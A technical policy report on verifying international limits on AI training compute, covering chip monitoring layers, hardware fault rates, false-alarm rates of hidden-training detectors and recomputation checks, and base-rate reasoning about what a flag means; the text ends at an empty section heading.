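# Alarm thresholds and tolerable false-alarm rates in verifying limits on AI computing

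## What would a compute treaty check, and what counts as an alarm?

A compute treaty is a proposed international agreement under which states would limit the computing power that anyone on their territory may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model, and let others check that the limit holds. Training is the stage at which a model learns from data. For the largest models, it takes months on thousands of specialised processors (AI chips). No compute treaty is in force, but several researchers have described how one could work. Most of their designs rely on automated measurements that will sometimes be wrong. Across hundreds of thousands of chips, even a small error rate regularly produces failed checks when nobody is cheating. Governments cannot meet over every failed check or safely ignore them all.

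In this report, the verifier is whoever checks compliance, and the inspected state is the one whose chips it checks. The verifier might be a rival government, as when the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's nuclear forces, or an international body such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

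### Why monitor chips?

A state that wants to train a large model needs electricity, data, algorithms and chips, and a treaty could in principle monitor any of them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, argue for monitoring chips largely by elimination. Electricity has many other uses, so accounting for it would require intrusive monitoring of much of the economy. Data and algorithms are easy to hide because they take up very little space. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that chips come through a narrow supply chain. They prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at splitting one training run across many sites, so several modest data centres can do the work of a large one.

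The inspected state declares which chips it has and how it is using them. The verifier tests those declarations, then determines whether enough chip time is unaccounted for to allow a violation.

The example from here on is a rule that bans undeclared training runs above a set amount of computation. Scher and Thiergart analyse a similar rule, which bans all runs above an agreed total. The amount of computation is only a rough proxy for danger, but a verifier can hope to measure it. Baker and colleagues expect any fixed limit to become easier to evade as chips multiply and algorithms improve. They call computation "large-scale" when it would take thousands of high-end chips several months. The illustrative limit used here is the work of 5,000 chips over 90 days, or 450,000 chip-days.

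A state could break this rule in three ways. It could train on declared chips and misreport the job, for example as chatbot traffic. It could report its declared jobs honestly but run undeclared work on the same chips. Or it could keep a cluster of chips that the verifier does not know about. (The framework of Baker and colleagues also covers honestly declared jobs that break rules on content or safety, which the example rule does not need.) A rational cheater takes whichever route is least well watched, so the chance of catching a violation roughly equals the chance of catching it on that route. Baker and colleagues note an exception, a cheater who uses every route a little and stays under the limit on each. They propose setting the limit for each route well below the overall limit.

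### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues sort the possible evidence into six layers. They define a layer as a family of similar methods that could cover every route to a violation by itself, so each extra layer adds redundancy. One layer is inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people.

The evidence from inside the chip is attestation, a signed report from the hardware about its identity, software or activity. An attestation can show which code and data produced a given model, and it is closer to the computation itself than any other evidence. It depends on secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved system software. Attestation is hard to trust because the inspected state has the chip in its own building and may have made it. Baker and colleagues cite several cases where individual researchers on small budgets broke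 the security features of leading manufacturers. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, has similar doubts about confidential computing, in which hardware runs an agreed program on private data without exposing the data. He thinks it is good enough to start with for commercial models, but would not bet on current versions against a determined United States or China. Replacing insecure chips would be expensive. Baker and colleagues put the price of 4 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, at $120 billion.

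Network records come from taps, devices that log a random sample of the data passing between chips. The records can show whether the traffic fits the declared job, because training across many chips requires a heavy exchange of updates, while answering users in text needs very little outside traffic. Scher and Thiergart would cap the bandwidth in and out of groups of, say, 128 chips, so that the groups could still serve text but could not efficiently train together. Tapping all traffic between chips would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware next to the chip, so the earliest taps would cover only part of the traffic.

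Sensor readings of power and utilisation can show roughly how much computation took place in total. Signs of hidden work would include declared jobs that run slower than they should, chips that draw more power than those jobs need, and a physical signature that does not match the declared work. Baker and colleagues pair the sensors with recomputation of sampled work, which can show that a declared job took place. The verifier reruns random segments of the job on trusted machines and compares the results. The match is only approximate, so someone has to decide how large a difference to tolerate, and that choice affects the false-alarm rate. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) combines recomputation with network taps in a design intended for quick installation in existing data centres. Each side supplies computers it trusts, and the two sides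 compare results.

None of these devices can detect a chip it is not attached to. To account for the other chips, the verifier needs inventories of how many chips there should be and where, and inspections to check whether they are there. Inspectors could follow random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, using cameras between visits. Scher and Thiergart think that physical inspections could begin at once if states granted access. The verifier might also check the location of newer chips by measuring how quickly they respond to servers in known places.

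The remaining layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Any of them can reveal any kind of violation, including a hidden cluster, because large projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. But a careful violator would confine the secret to a small, well-vetted team. These layers rarely produce evidence, and what they produce is in words, so false-alarm statistics apply mainly to the chips, taps and sensors.

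Most of that technical equipment does not yet exist in a form rival states could rely on. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of approaches needed years of research and development, and Baker and colleagues expected the technical layers to remain open to circumvention until that work was done. Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that small violations may be hard to distinguish from statistical noise when methods rely on random sampling and approximation. This problem matters more for alarms, and better security would not remove it.

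### From a failed check to a finding

Every worked example uses the same reference fleet of 200,000 monitored chips in one inspected state. This fleet is also illustrative, and it is modest in size. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024 alone. A run at the limit takes 5,000 chips, or 2.5% of the fleet, for 90 days, which is 450,000 chip-days. If the verifier can account for 95% of chip time, 900,000 chip-days remain unexplained over those 90 days, enough for two such runs. If it can account for 99%, 180,000 remain unexplained, too few for a run. Over 225 days, however, the unexplained 1% would reach 450,000 chip-days, enough for one run.

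Suppose a chip's power sensor reads 14% above what the declared job should draw, and the agreed tolerance is 10%. This produces a flag, meaning that one automated check on one chip or workload fell outside its agreed tolerance. The chip may be doing extra work, but a badly calibrated sensor, a failing fan or a poor estimate of the job's power needs would give the same reading. How often this happens has to be measured, as the next section discusses. At this stage, the system logs the flag and perhaps repeats the check, without alerting government officials.

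Suppose that within a week 300 chips in the same building show the same excess, and the network records from their racks don't fit the declared jobs either. This pattern crosses the treaty's threshold, the score or count that triggers a flag or alarm. It raises an alarm, which is a signal, usually built from many flags, that the treaty parties must answer. The inspected state must explain the pattern, but it is not being accused of a violation, and the cause may be innocent. A software update sent to the whole building overnight, for example, could raise power draw and change traffic on all 300 chips. Engineers call this a common-cause fault, one innocent failure that produces many flags at once. It can look like a coordinated violation, which would also affect many chips together.

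The verifier then investigates and reaches a finding, which is a formal judgement that the state did or did not break the treaty. The finding will not be certain, and Baker and colleagues mention 90% confidence as a level that a verifier might accept. They suggest that the treaty could treat a state's refusal to cooperate as a breach of procedure, and that the verifier could presume the state is hiding something worse. Punishment is a separate step. In the nuclear case, the IAEA verifies compliance and refers apparent breaches to states for enforcement, mainly through the UN Security Council.

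### Four ways a check can turn out

A check can flag a compliant chip or miss a violating one. The table gives invented counts for one day in the reference fleet, when 5,000 chips are working on an undeclared run. Each chip is checked once. The check wrongly flags one compliant chip in a thousand, and it catches only one violating chip in ten because the cheater has disguised the work.

| | Compliant chips (195,000) | Chips on the undeclared run (5,000) |
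|---|---|---|
| **Flag** | False alarm: 195 | Detection: 500 |
| **No flag** | Correct pass: 194,805 | Miss: 4,500 |

The false-alarm rate, also called the false-positive rate, is the share of checks on compliant activity that wrongly raise a flag or alarm. Here it is 195 out of 195,000, or 0.1% per check. The unit matters because false flags add up over many checks. At one check per chip per day, this rate would produce about 200 flags a day in a fully compliant fleet, or about 73,000 a year.

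A false alarm in this sense can come from an accurate measurement. If a failing fan makes a chip draw too much power and a sensor registers the excess, the sensor has worked correctly, but the alarm is false because nobody violated the treaty.

Detection probability is the chance that a violation of a stated size raises a flag or alarm within a stated time. For a single violating chip on a single day, it is 500 out of 5,000, or 10%, and the other 90% are misses. The run as a whole is almost certain to raise at least one flag that day if the checks fail independently, but an honest fleet would raise flags that day too. The useful figure is therefore the chance that the flags add up to an alarm before the run is finished.

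The last term, the base rate, is how common violations are among the things to be checked. On the day in the table, it is 5,000 chips in 200,000, or 2.5%. But the verifier does not know that a violation is under way that day. If it believes there is a 1% chance of a run of this size, and otherwise no violation, the base rate for a randomly chosen chip falls to 0.025%, or one in 4,000. The base rate has to be estimated, partly by judging another government's honesty, and the inspected state will presumably estimate it lower than the verifier does.

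### The diplomatic position in late 2026

Governments have not yet agreed to anything that would need these definitions. In September 2026, US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to set up what CBS News called a safety channel (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's Foreign Ministry spoke of a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with a round of talks due in November, and a line of communication for AI-related incidents. By 11 November, the plan was for the dialogue to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

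The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that their disputes over AI chips and export controls were still open. The next day Trump announced that they would draw up "joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, found no detail on what the guardrails would contain, when negotiations would happen or how the two countries would apply them. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (SI is short for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI) reported that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep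 humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

As reported, none of these arrangements limits training, requires either country to declare its chips, or gives anyone a right to inspect them. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the incident channel, each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

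## How often would chips raise flags with nobody cheating?

A verifier needs to know how often chips give readings outside an agreed tolerance when nobody is cheating. Most of the evidence on this comes from small laboratory trials. Data-centre operators mostly publish figures on stopped training jobs, which cost them money. Those figures don't directly show the flag rate, because many faults that stop a job would never raise a flag, and many flags would come from chips with no fault. They still matter, because a stopped job changes what the sensors and network taps record.

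### Faults that stop a job

The best-known fleet figure comes from Meta, which reported in 2024 that it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 405B model on up to 16,384 H100s. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-chip cluster, repeats the figure. Meta's count works out to nearly eight interruptions a day, or one per chip every 5.8 years. At the same rate per chip, the reference fleet of 200,000 chips would have about 95 a day.

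Failure rates at other clusters are quite different. Two papers on recovering from faults, *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) and *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), collect failure rates from earlier work. The table scales some of these to the reference fleet. The last column is illustrative and assumes that failures rise in proportion to the number of chips.

| Cluster or estimate | Published rate | Failures per day in the reference fleet |
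|---|---|---|
| 3,000 chips (*The Ghost in the Datacenter*) | One every 56.6 hours at best | 28 |
| Meta's Llama 3 run, up to 16,384 H100s (*From Detection to Recovery*) | 419 in 54 days | 95 |
| Estimate for 100,000 chips (*From Detection to Recovery*) | One every 30 minutes | 96 |
| Projection for a job on 131,072 chips (*Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake*) | One every 14 minutes | 157 |
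| Meta's OPT-175B run, 992 A100s (*The Ghost in the Datacenter*) | One restart every 14 hours | 346 |

The highest figure is twelve times the lowest, probably in part because operators counted different events, such as restarts or hardware failures. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* attributes 30% of failures in large-scale training to the chips and the links between them, 17% to memory, and 41% to software and networks. So although 95 a day is a reasonable middle value for interruptions, it overstates how often the chips themselves break.

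It is also a poor guide to how many flags the verifier would receive. Large training jobs synchronize thousands of chips, so one bad chip or cable can halt all of them. A broken chip stops sending readings, and the healthy chips sit idle until the job restarts, drawing far less power than the declared work should need. If every chip were scored separately, one broken part could produce thousands of flags, which is one reason to have rules for combining them.

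The verifier needs a separate rule for missing readings. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,168 Nvidia chips in Delta, a research computer at the University of Illinois, over 855 days to May 2024. The servers holding them were available 99.5% of the time. In one incident a chip's control processor stalled, and it took 23 hours to return the server to service. If the reference fleet had the same availability, about 1,000 chips would be out of service at any moment. Over 90 days that comes to about 90,000 chip-days, a fifth of what a run at the illustrative limit needs. Nearly all of those chips would be broken or under repair. But a missing reading alone does not show whether a chip is broken or someone has disconnected it to use it elsewhere, so the verifier would want repair records and occasional inspections.

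Network equipment fails too. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, 0.057% of the links between servers and their nearest switch fail each month at Alibaba, the Chinese cloud company. With one such link per chip, the reference fleet would lose about 114 links a month, or roughly four a day. Each failure would leave a gap in the traffic records.

### Faults that leave the job running

Faults that do not stop the work are closer to what a treaty check would pick up. On Delta, errors in NVLink, Nvidia's connection between chips in the same server, occurred once every 6.9 hours across the system. Cui and colleagues found that 66% of these errors ended in a failed job. In the other 34%, the job finished normally, which they credit to hardware that detects and resends damaged data.

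At that rate, the reference fleet would have roughly 600 to 820 NVLink errors a day. The lower figure is based on all of Delta's chips, and the higher one leaves out 320 newly installed chips that were barely in use. The job would keep running after 200 to 280 of these errors. Resending data adds traffic and slows the job a little, so a check on traffic or speed could detect it, although most of these delays would presumably be too small to exceed a sensible tolerance.

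Errors in the power management unit, which sets a chip's clock speed and voltage, are rarer but could matter more for power checks. When the rest of the system loses contact with this unit, the chip may be unable to change its clock speed, and it would then draw more or less power than the declared job implies. On Delta, 82% of these errors led to memory-management errors, which nearly always killed the job. The other 18% could raise a power flag on a chip that was still working, even though nobody was cheating.

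Silent data corruption is the hardest hardware fault to explain to a verifier. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) defines it as a processor producing incorrect results with no sign of a hardware error. It gets past the error-correcting codes that protect a chip's memory (*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, 2026). If the verifier reran a corrupted segment of work on a sound chip, the results would differ, and an honest operator would have no error log as evidence of the fault.

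*LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta blamed silent corruption for six of its interruptions in those 54 days. That is 1.4% of all the interruptions, and the same rate would produce about 1.4 a day in the reference fleet. The true rate of corruption must be higher, because the count includes only corruption that interrupted the job and was then traced. Google estimated one event every week or two while training its Gemini models, but we can't scale that rate to the reference fleet without knowing how many chips Google used.

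Recomputation would catch only some of these events, because the verifier reruns only a sample of the work. If it reran 1% and each corruption affected a single segment, 1.4 events a day would produce about one flag every ten weeks. A chip with a permanent defect, however, could corrupt segment after segment. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* reports that silent corruption affected about one machine in 1,000 in Meta's fleet. If the reference fleet had eight chips per machine, the same rate would mean 25 affected machines, holding 200 chips. The comparison is loose, because *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* notes that the earlier fleet reports from Meta, Google and Alibaba covered clusters of ordinary processors (CPUs).

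Researchers have studied what corruption does in more detail than how often it happens. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* describes three million simulator-hours of injecting faults into a model of a data-centre chip to find patterns in the wrong results. The experiments in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* introduced faults into the training of small language models, and some faults that began in one place damaged the whole training process. This work could help an investigator recognise a corrupted result, but it doesn't show how often corruption occurs across a fleet of chips.

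### Attestation failures after updates

Security hardware attests to a chip's software by calculating a short fingerprint of each program and signing it. The verifier then looks for that fingerprint on a list of approved versions. Any change to the program, including a legitimate update, changes the fingerprint. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) explains that the verifier cannot tell from the new fingerprint whether an attacker or the manufacturer changed the program, so it records a violation.

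The remedy in that paper is to attach digital signatures to each update, so that monitoring systems can recognise the changed files as genuine. A trusted organisation has to hold the signing key. Under a treaty, both sides would have to trust that organisation, and it would have to approve each update before anyone installed it.

The number of flags after an update would therefore depend mostly on timing. Suppose 1% of the reference fleet installs an update before the approved list includes it. The verifier would receive 2,000 attestation flags, all with the same unfamiliar fingerprint. The 1% is invented, and the parties could bring the real figure close to zero by agreeing to add each update to the list before anyone installs it. That order would be harder to keep for urgent security fixes, which Cui and colleagues mention as a reason for restarting an entire system. An operator with a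 serious security hole will not want to wait while a rival government's engineers study the fix.

### Honest work that looks like training

A healthy chip running approved software can also raise a flag because its work resembles something else. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested how well a program could tell from a chip's built-in readings whether it was training an AI model. They recorded nine signals once a second, including power draw, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference (using a finished model, for example to answer questions) and 185 were other work such as rendering or cryptocurrency mining.

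The program was a random forest, a set of 400 decision trees that vote on the answer. It correctly identified 98.90% of training and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the other work as training. The paper describes these as results on held-out runs, meaning runs not used to build the program. But according to a footnote, the scored sample was 26,496 windows of 30 seconds, taken from 1,396 runs, so the false-positive rate is most likely per window rather than per run.

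Suppose every chip in the reference fleet is doing honest work other than training. If each chip is judged once a day, a false-alarm rate of 3.06% produces 6,120 false flags a day. If each chip is judged every 30 seconds, the same rate produces 17.6 million a day, or 88 per chip.

Those flags would probably not be spread evenly across the chips. Accuracy was 98.15% with five-second windows and stayed between 98.2% and 99.0% for windows from 15 seconds to two minutes. If random noise in the readings caused the errors, longer windows should have removed many of them, so this suggests that certain honest workloads look like training however long the program monitors them. Rahman and Tajdari found a similar overlap with a simpler measure, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic, which put 101 of 286 non-training configurations within the range typical of training. Their classifier does better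 because it also uses patterns over time, but a data centre that spent all day running a workload that resembles training could still be flagged all day.

The chips' readings also don't exactly match those of other instruments. Rahman and Tajdari compared a chip's reported power with a plug-in meter on a desktop computer. For ordinary workloads, the typical error in predicting the meter's reading from the chip's was 38 watts. On a chip that draws 400 watts, that error would nearly equal the 10% power tolerance assumed in the earlier example.

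An inspected state might also forge the chip's own readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power supply of one H200, a newer Nvidia chip. They collected 930 five-second traces of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI computation. Their program sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even when the language models were new to it.

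The remaining 3% is not a false-alarm rate, because it also includes training mistaken for inference, which is a miss, and inference mistaken for non-AI work, which might not matter under a treaty on training. The best evidence on false alarms is in an appendix, where Gargiulo and Kulp test a rule they had added to catch a disguised form of training by looking for a brief dip in power. They set the rule's threshold so that it relabelled none of their recordings of inference and non-AI work as training, which guaranteed that it added no false alarms on those recordings. When they instead set the threshold on some of the recordings and tested the rule on the rest, it did add false alarms, and the increase was about four times as large for one version of the classifier as for another.

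If a threshold is set at the highest of *n* honest scores, the next honest score from the same source has one chance in *n* + 1 of exceeding it. Gargiulo and Kulp had 420 recordings of inference and non-AI work, so a threshold set at the highest score among them would have an expected false-alarm rate of about 0.24% per check. At one check per chip per day, that is 475 flags a day in the reference fleet, from a detector that had raised none in the laboratory. The true number could well be higher, because the 420 recordings were ten repeats each of only 42 workloads.

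Both teams also tested attempts at evasion. On types of disguise new to the classifier, Rahman and Tajdari's average detection rate was 43% in the hardest case and more than 99% when the training used several chips. Gargiulo and Kulp detected their hardest disguise 48% to 88% of the time, or 98% to 100% with the extra rule. These rates come from tests of a few chosen strategies and do not change the false-alarm rates above.

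### Recomputed work that does not quite match

Even when nobody cheats, recomputed results match the originals only approximately, because computers round numbers as they calculate and the order of operations affects the last digits. For example, (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). The order depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the machine is handling at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the same model was given the same input 1,000 times, always picked its most likely next word, and produced 80 different outputs.

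DiFR is a method for checking inference despite this variation. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each step it scores every possible token. The software adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total. A starting number, called the seed, determines all of the noise. If the operator shares the seed, the verifier can reproduce the noise exactly, so any remaining differences come from the calculation.

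The verifier feeds the finished text through its own trusted copy of the model. At each position it works out which token it would have picked, then takes the difference between two totals:

*d* = (total for the verifier's token) − (total for the operator's token)

If both sides picked the same token, *d* is zero. A small *d* suggests a near tie that rounding could have decided, but larger values are harder to explain that way. The verifier caps extreme values, averages *d* over a batch of tokens and raises a flag if the average exceeds a threshold.

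To set the threshold, the verifier first runs the agreed model on trusted machines, in every hardware and software arrangement that the parties accept, and records the scores. It then pools the scores to see how much honest results vary, and sets the threshold near the edge of that range. Karvonen and colleagues pooled results from two types of Nvidia chip, the A100 and the H200, working singly or in groups of four. They used half of their data to tune the detector and the other half to test it, judging it at false-positive rates of up to 1% per batch. They chose that level, so it is not an estimate of how often a working data centre would exceed the threshold. At one batch per chip per day, 1% would mean 2,000 flags a day in the reference fleet.

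The next table shows how performance changed with the number of tokens for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the most difficult of the three models tested. The score covers only false-positive rates below 1% per batch. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect separation.

| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | Model rounded to 4 bits | Stored working values rounded to 8 bits | Slightly more random choice of tokens |
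|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

For the first three deviations, a larger batch solves the problem. Most tokens match even when the operator has changed something, so a few tokens provide little evidence. Random errors partly cancel when averaged, so four times as many independent tokens halve the noise in the average. The verifier can then detect smaller deviations at the same false-positive rate, or raise fewer false flags at the same detection probability.

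The last column does not improve at all. Results from honest A100s and H200s differed by more than this small deviation changed them, and averaging over 10,000 tokens does not remove a steady difference. When both sides used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the deviation. An agreement that accepts many kinds of equipment therefore has a lower probability of detection.

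Someone also has to decide which software setups count as honest. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a widely used software package from the company Hugging Face picked the same token as the verifier only 95% of the time. Operators who rounded the stored working values to 8 bits, which the experiment treated as a violation, matched 96% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face results out of their main pool because including them would have made the tolerance too loose. They leave it to the user to decide whether to accept such differences, and in a treaty the parties would have to negotiate this. A state that honestly used a package outside the agreed pool could fail every check, whatever false-positive rate the verifier had calculated.

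Training is harder to recompute than inference because each step starts from the result of the one before. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for customers to audit a cloud company that adapts a model for them. The company saves its progress at regular points, and the auditor reruns the block of work between two points and accepts a result within a set tolerance. Longer blocks produced larger errors because rounding differences accumulated. DiFR avoids this build-up across tokens because the verifier follows the text that the operator produced. In training, shorter blocks limit the build-up, but the operator then has to save its progress more often.

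The number format also affects how often honest work raises flags. In Jin and colleagues' checks on inference, the errors in bfloat16, a compact format common in AI work, were so large that a tolerance wide enough for honest results would also have let through deliberate changes. Using float32, a more precise format, reduced the errors by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. A verifier could ask for float32 in work it plans to recompute, though that work would run somewhat slower and use more memory.

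### What short trials leave out

Rahman and Tajdari's 1,404 runs total about 117 chip-hours, which the reference fleet would use in two seconds. A trial this small can show that a method works, but it cannot cover the variety of a real fleet.

Unfamiliar work is the most obvious gap. When Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier on all but one of their honest workloads and tested it on the one left out, its accuracy averaged 97.6%. It did better on unfamiliar chips, with accuracy above 99% on each chip model when trained only on the other eight. Their tests also left out some of the most common work in data centres, including inference for many users at once and large-scale data processing. The tests used at most eight chips at a time, all made by Nvidia.

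DiFR found the same problem in public services. Karvonen and colleagues tested five that offered the same Llama model, and two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, differed noticeably from the reference. Both were using an older template for laying out conversations, with older standing instructions to the model, and the researchers thought this probably explained much of the difference. Neither service was necessarily doing anything wrong, but a verifier with a strict threshold would have flagged every large batch from them.

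Ageing is harder to study in a short trial. Heavy training can expose latent defects in chips that passed their factory tests, according to *LLM-PRISM*, so a chip that was sound during calibration may not stay sound. Old data may also be a poor guide to new hardware. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites an earlier study in which memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent on an H100 as on the older A100. A threshold would need to be recalibrated as chips wear out and new models replace them.

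A single chip may also log the same error repeatedly. Cui and colleagues found bursts of such errors on Delta, and they merged identical messages from a chip into one error when each came within five seconds of the last. Using limits of up to 20 seconds made little difference. A verifier that skipped this step would count one fault many times. Some faults last much longer than a burst, and one memory fault persisted for 17 days because nobody was monitoring the chip closely enough to reset it.

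An average rate per check doesn't show whether the flags are spread across all the chips or come from a few. The earlier example's false-alarm rate of 0.1% per daily check, or about 200 flags a day, could mean that every chip raises a flag about once in 1,000 days, or that one chip in 1,000 raises a flag every day. In the first case, repeating the check would clear nearly all the flags. In the second, the repeat would fail too, but the operator could remove most of the flags by replacing 200 chips. The verifier therefore needs to record which chips raise flags as well as how many do.

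A short trial on the working fleet would fill many of these gaps. If *n* independent checks produce no false alarms, the verifier can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% per check therefore takes 3,000 clean checks, and showing that it is below one in a million takes 3 million. At one check per chip per day, the reference fleet of 200,000 chips would complete 3 million checks in 15 days. However, repeated checks on the same chip are not fully independent, so those 15 days of data would be weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

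The larger difficulty is that the fleet has to be compliant while the verifier calibrates its checks. Karvonen and colleagues could assume this because they used machines they trusted. A verifier that calibrated on the inspected state's own chips would depend on the state's honesty during calibration, and any undeclared work done then would become part of the detector's baseline.

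## What does one flag tell the verifier, and where should its threshold sit?

Suppose the verifier has measured its error rates and then flags one chip in the reference fleet. The false-alarm rate alone does not show how likely it is that the chip is being used to break the treaty. A rate of 3% per check means that 3% of checks on compliant chips raise a flag, not that 3% of flags are false. If most of the fleet is compliant, nearly all flags could be false.

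### Counting true and false flags

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses a chip's built-in readings to detect whether the chip is training a model. It detected 98.90% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. Suppose the verifier runs it once on each of the 200,000 chips (one sweep), and the inspected state has declared no training on any of them. If nobody is cheating, the sweep produces 6,120 false flags, as before. If 2,000 chips are secretly training, the classifier flags 1,978 of them and 6,059 of the 198,000 compliant chips, so about 25% of the flags are true. The table repeats this illustrative calculation for other numbers of chips.

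| Chips secretly training | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6,120 | 0% |
| 100 | 99 | 6,117 | 1.6% |
| 2,000 | 1,978 | 6,059 | 25% |
| 5,000 (a run at the illustrative limit) | 4,945 | 5,967 | 45% |

If 100 chips were secretly training, a classifier that caught all of them would add only one true flag, and the share of flags that are true would stay at 1.6%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth of its measured value would raise that share to 14%. When violations are rare, compliant chips produce most of the flags, so the false-alarm rate matters much more than the last few percentage points of the detection rate.

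Bayes' rule gives the same results as a formula. If *p* is the base rate, *D* the detection probability per check and *F* the false-alarm rate per check, then:

share of flags that are true = *pD* / (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

The top of the fraction counts true flags, and the bottom counts all flags, both as a share of the fleet.

Odds often make the calculation easier. If 2,000 chips in 200,000 are training, the odds that a randomly chosen chip is one of them are 1 to 99. A flag is about 32 times (98.90/3.06) as probable from a training chip as from a compliant one, a figure called the flag's likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds by 32 gives 32 to 99, or about one chance in four that a flagged chip is training.

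The same rule applies to a chip that passes. In the 2,000-chip case, only about one passing chip in 8,700 is secretly training. That figure is low partly because 99% of the chips were compliant to begin with. Even a check that never flagged anything would be right about 99% of the chips it passed.

Rahman and Tajdari also report that 97.39% of the classifier's flags in the test were correct, a measure called precision. Precision depends on the mix of work in the test, and the published error rates imply that training accounted for about 54% of the 30-second windows scored. Multiplying those slightly better than even odds by a likelihood ratio of 32 gives odds of about 37 to 1, which matches the published precision. The verifier would get the same precision only if more than half of the fleet were secretly training.

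For each window, the classifier estimates the probability that the chip is training. If these scores are calibrated to a test in which about half the windows were training, they will be far too high for a fleet where one chip in 10,000 is training. In that fleet, a score of 90% corresponds to a probability of less than 0.1%.

### The same problem in computer security

People who look for break-ins on computer networks faced this problem long before anyone proposed monitoring AI chips. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users and a million log records a day. He assumed two break-ins a day, each leaving ten records, so the base rate, the share of records that came from break-ins, was two in 100,000. People commonly ignore the base rate when judging what a positive test means, and this is the fallacy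 in his title.

Axelsson calculated that even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 events for two-thirds of its alarms (flags, in this report's terms) to be true. He treated ten records as one event, which gives about 100,000 events a day, so that rate would produce one false alarm a day alongside two real break-ins. At a rate of one in 1,000, there would be about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of alarms would be true.

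He then compared this requirement with published tests of real detectors. A few came close to meeting it. Others had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, so only between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would be true. He also doubted that operators would keep investigating alarms. Drawing on research in power stations and other industrial plants, he thought most would stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms were false.

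The reference fleet could have a higher base rate than Axelsson's site. If 100 chips were secretly training, the rate would be one in 2,000, or 25 times his figure. Even then, the classifier's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 3.06% to about 0.025% per check for two-thirds of the flags to be true.

The comparison with intrusion detection is imperfect, because a break-in may leave only a few traces, while a training run lasts for months. Axelsson asked how much data a detector should examine before we can say it has missed an intrusion. A chip that isn't flagged in one 30-second window can still be flagged in many later ones, so the verifier has less reason to accept a high false-alarm rate in each window in order to catch every violation immediately.

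One of Axelsson's criticisms of the tests also applies to chip monitoring. In the largest evaluation he reviewed, detection fell sharply on new attacks, but false alarms did not rise to match. He suspected this was because the evaluators had varied the attacks between training and testing but not the honest traffic. A false-alarm rate from such a test would be too low for a network with unfamiliar honest traffic.

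In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher and colleagues (2022) re-examined Axelsson's argument and called on researchers to analyse false positives as closely as true positives. For a treaty, that would mean recording the cause of each false flag. If one honest workload causes a third of them, the parties can agree on how to recognise it, which lowers the false-alarm rate without changing the threshold.

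### Moving the threshold

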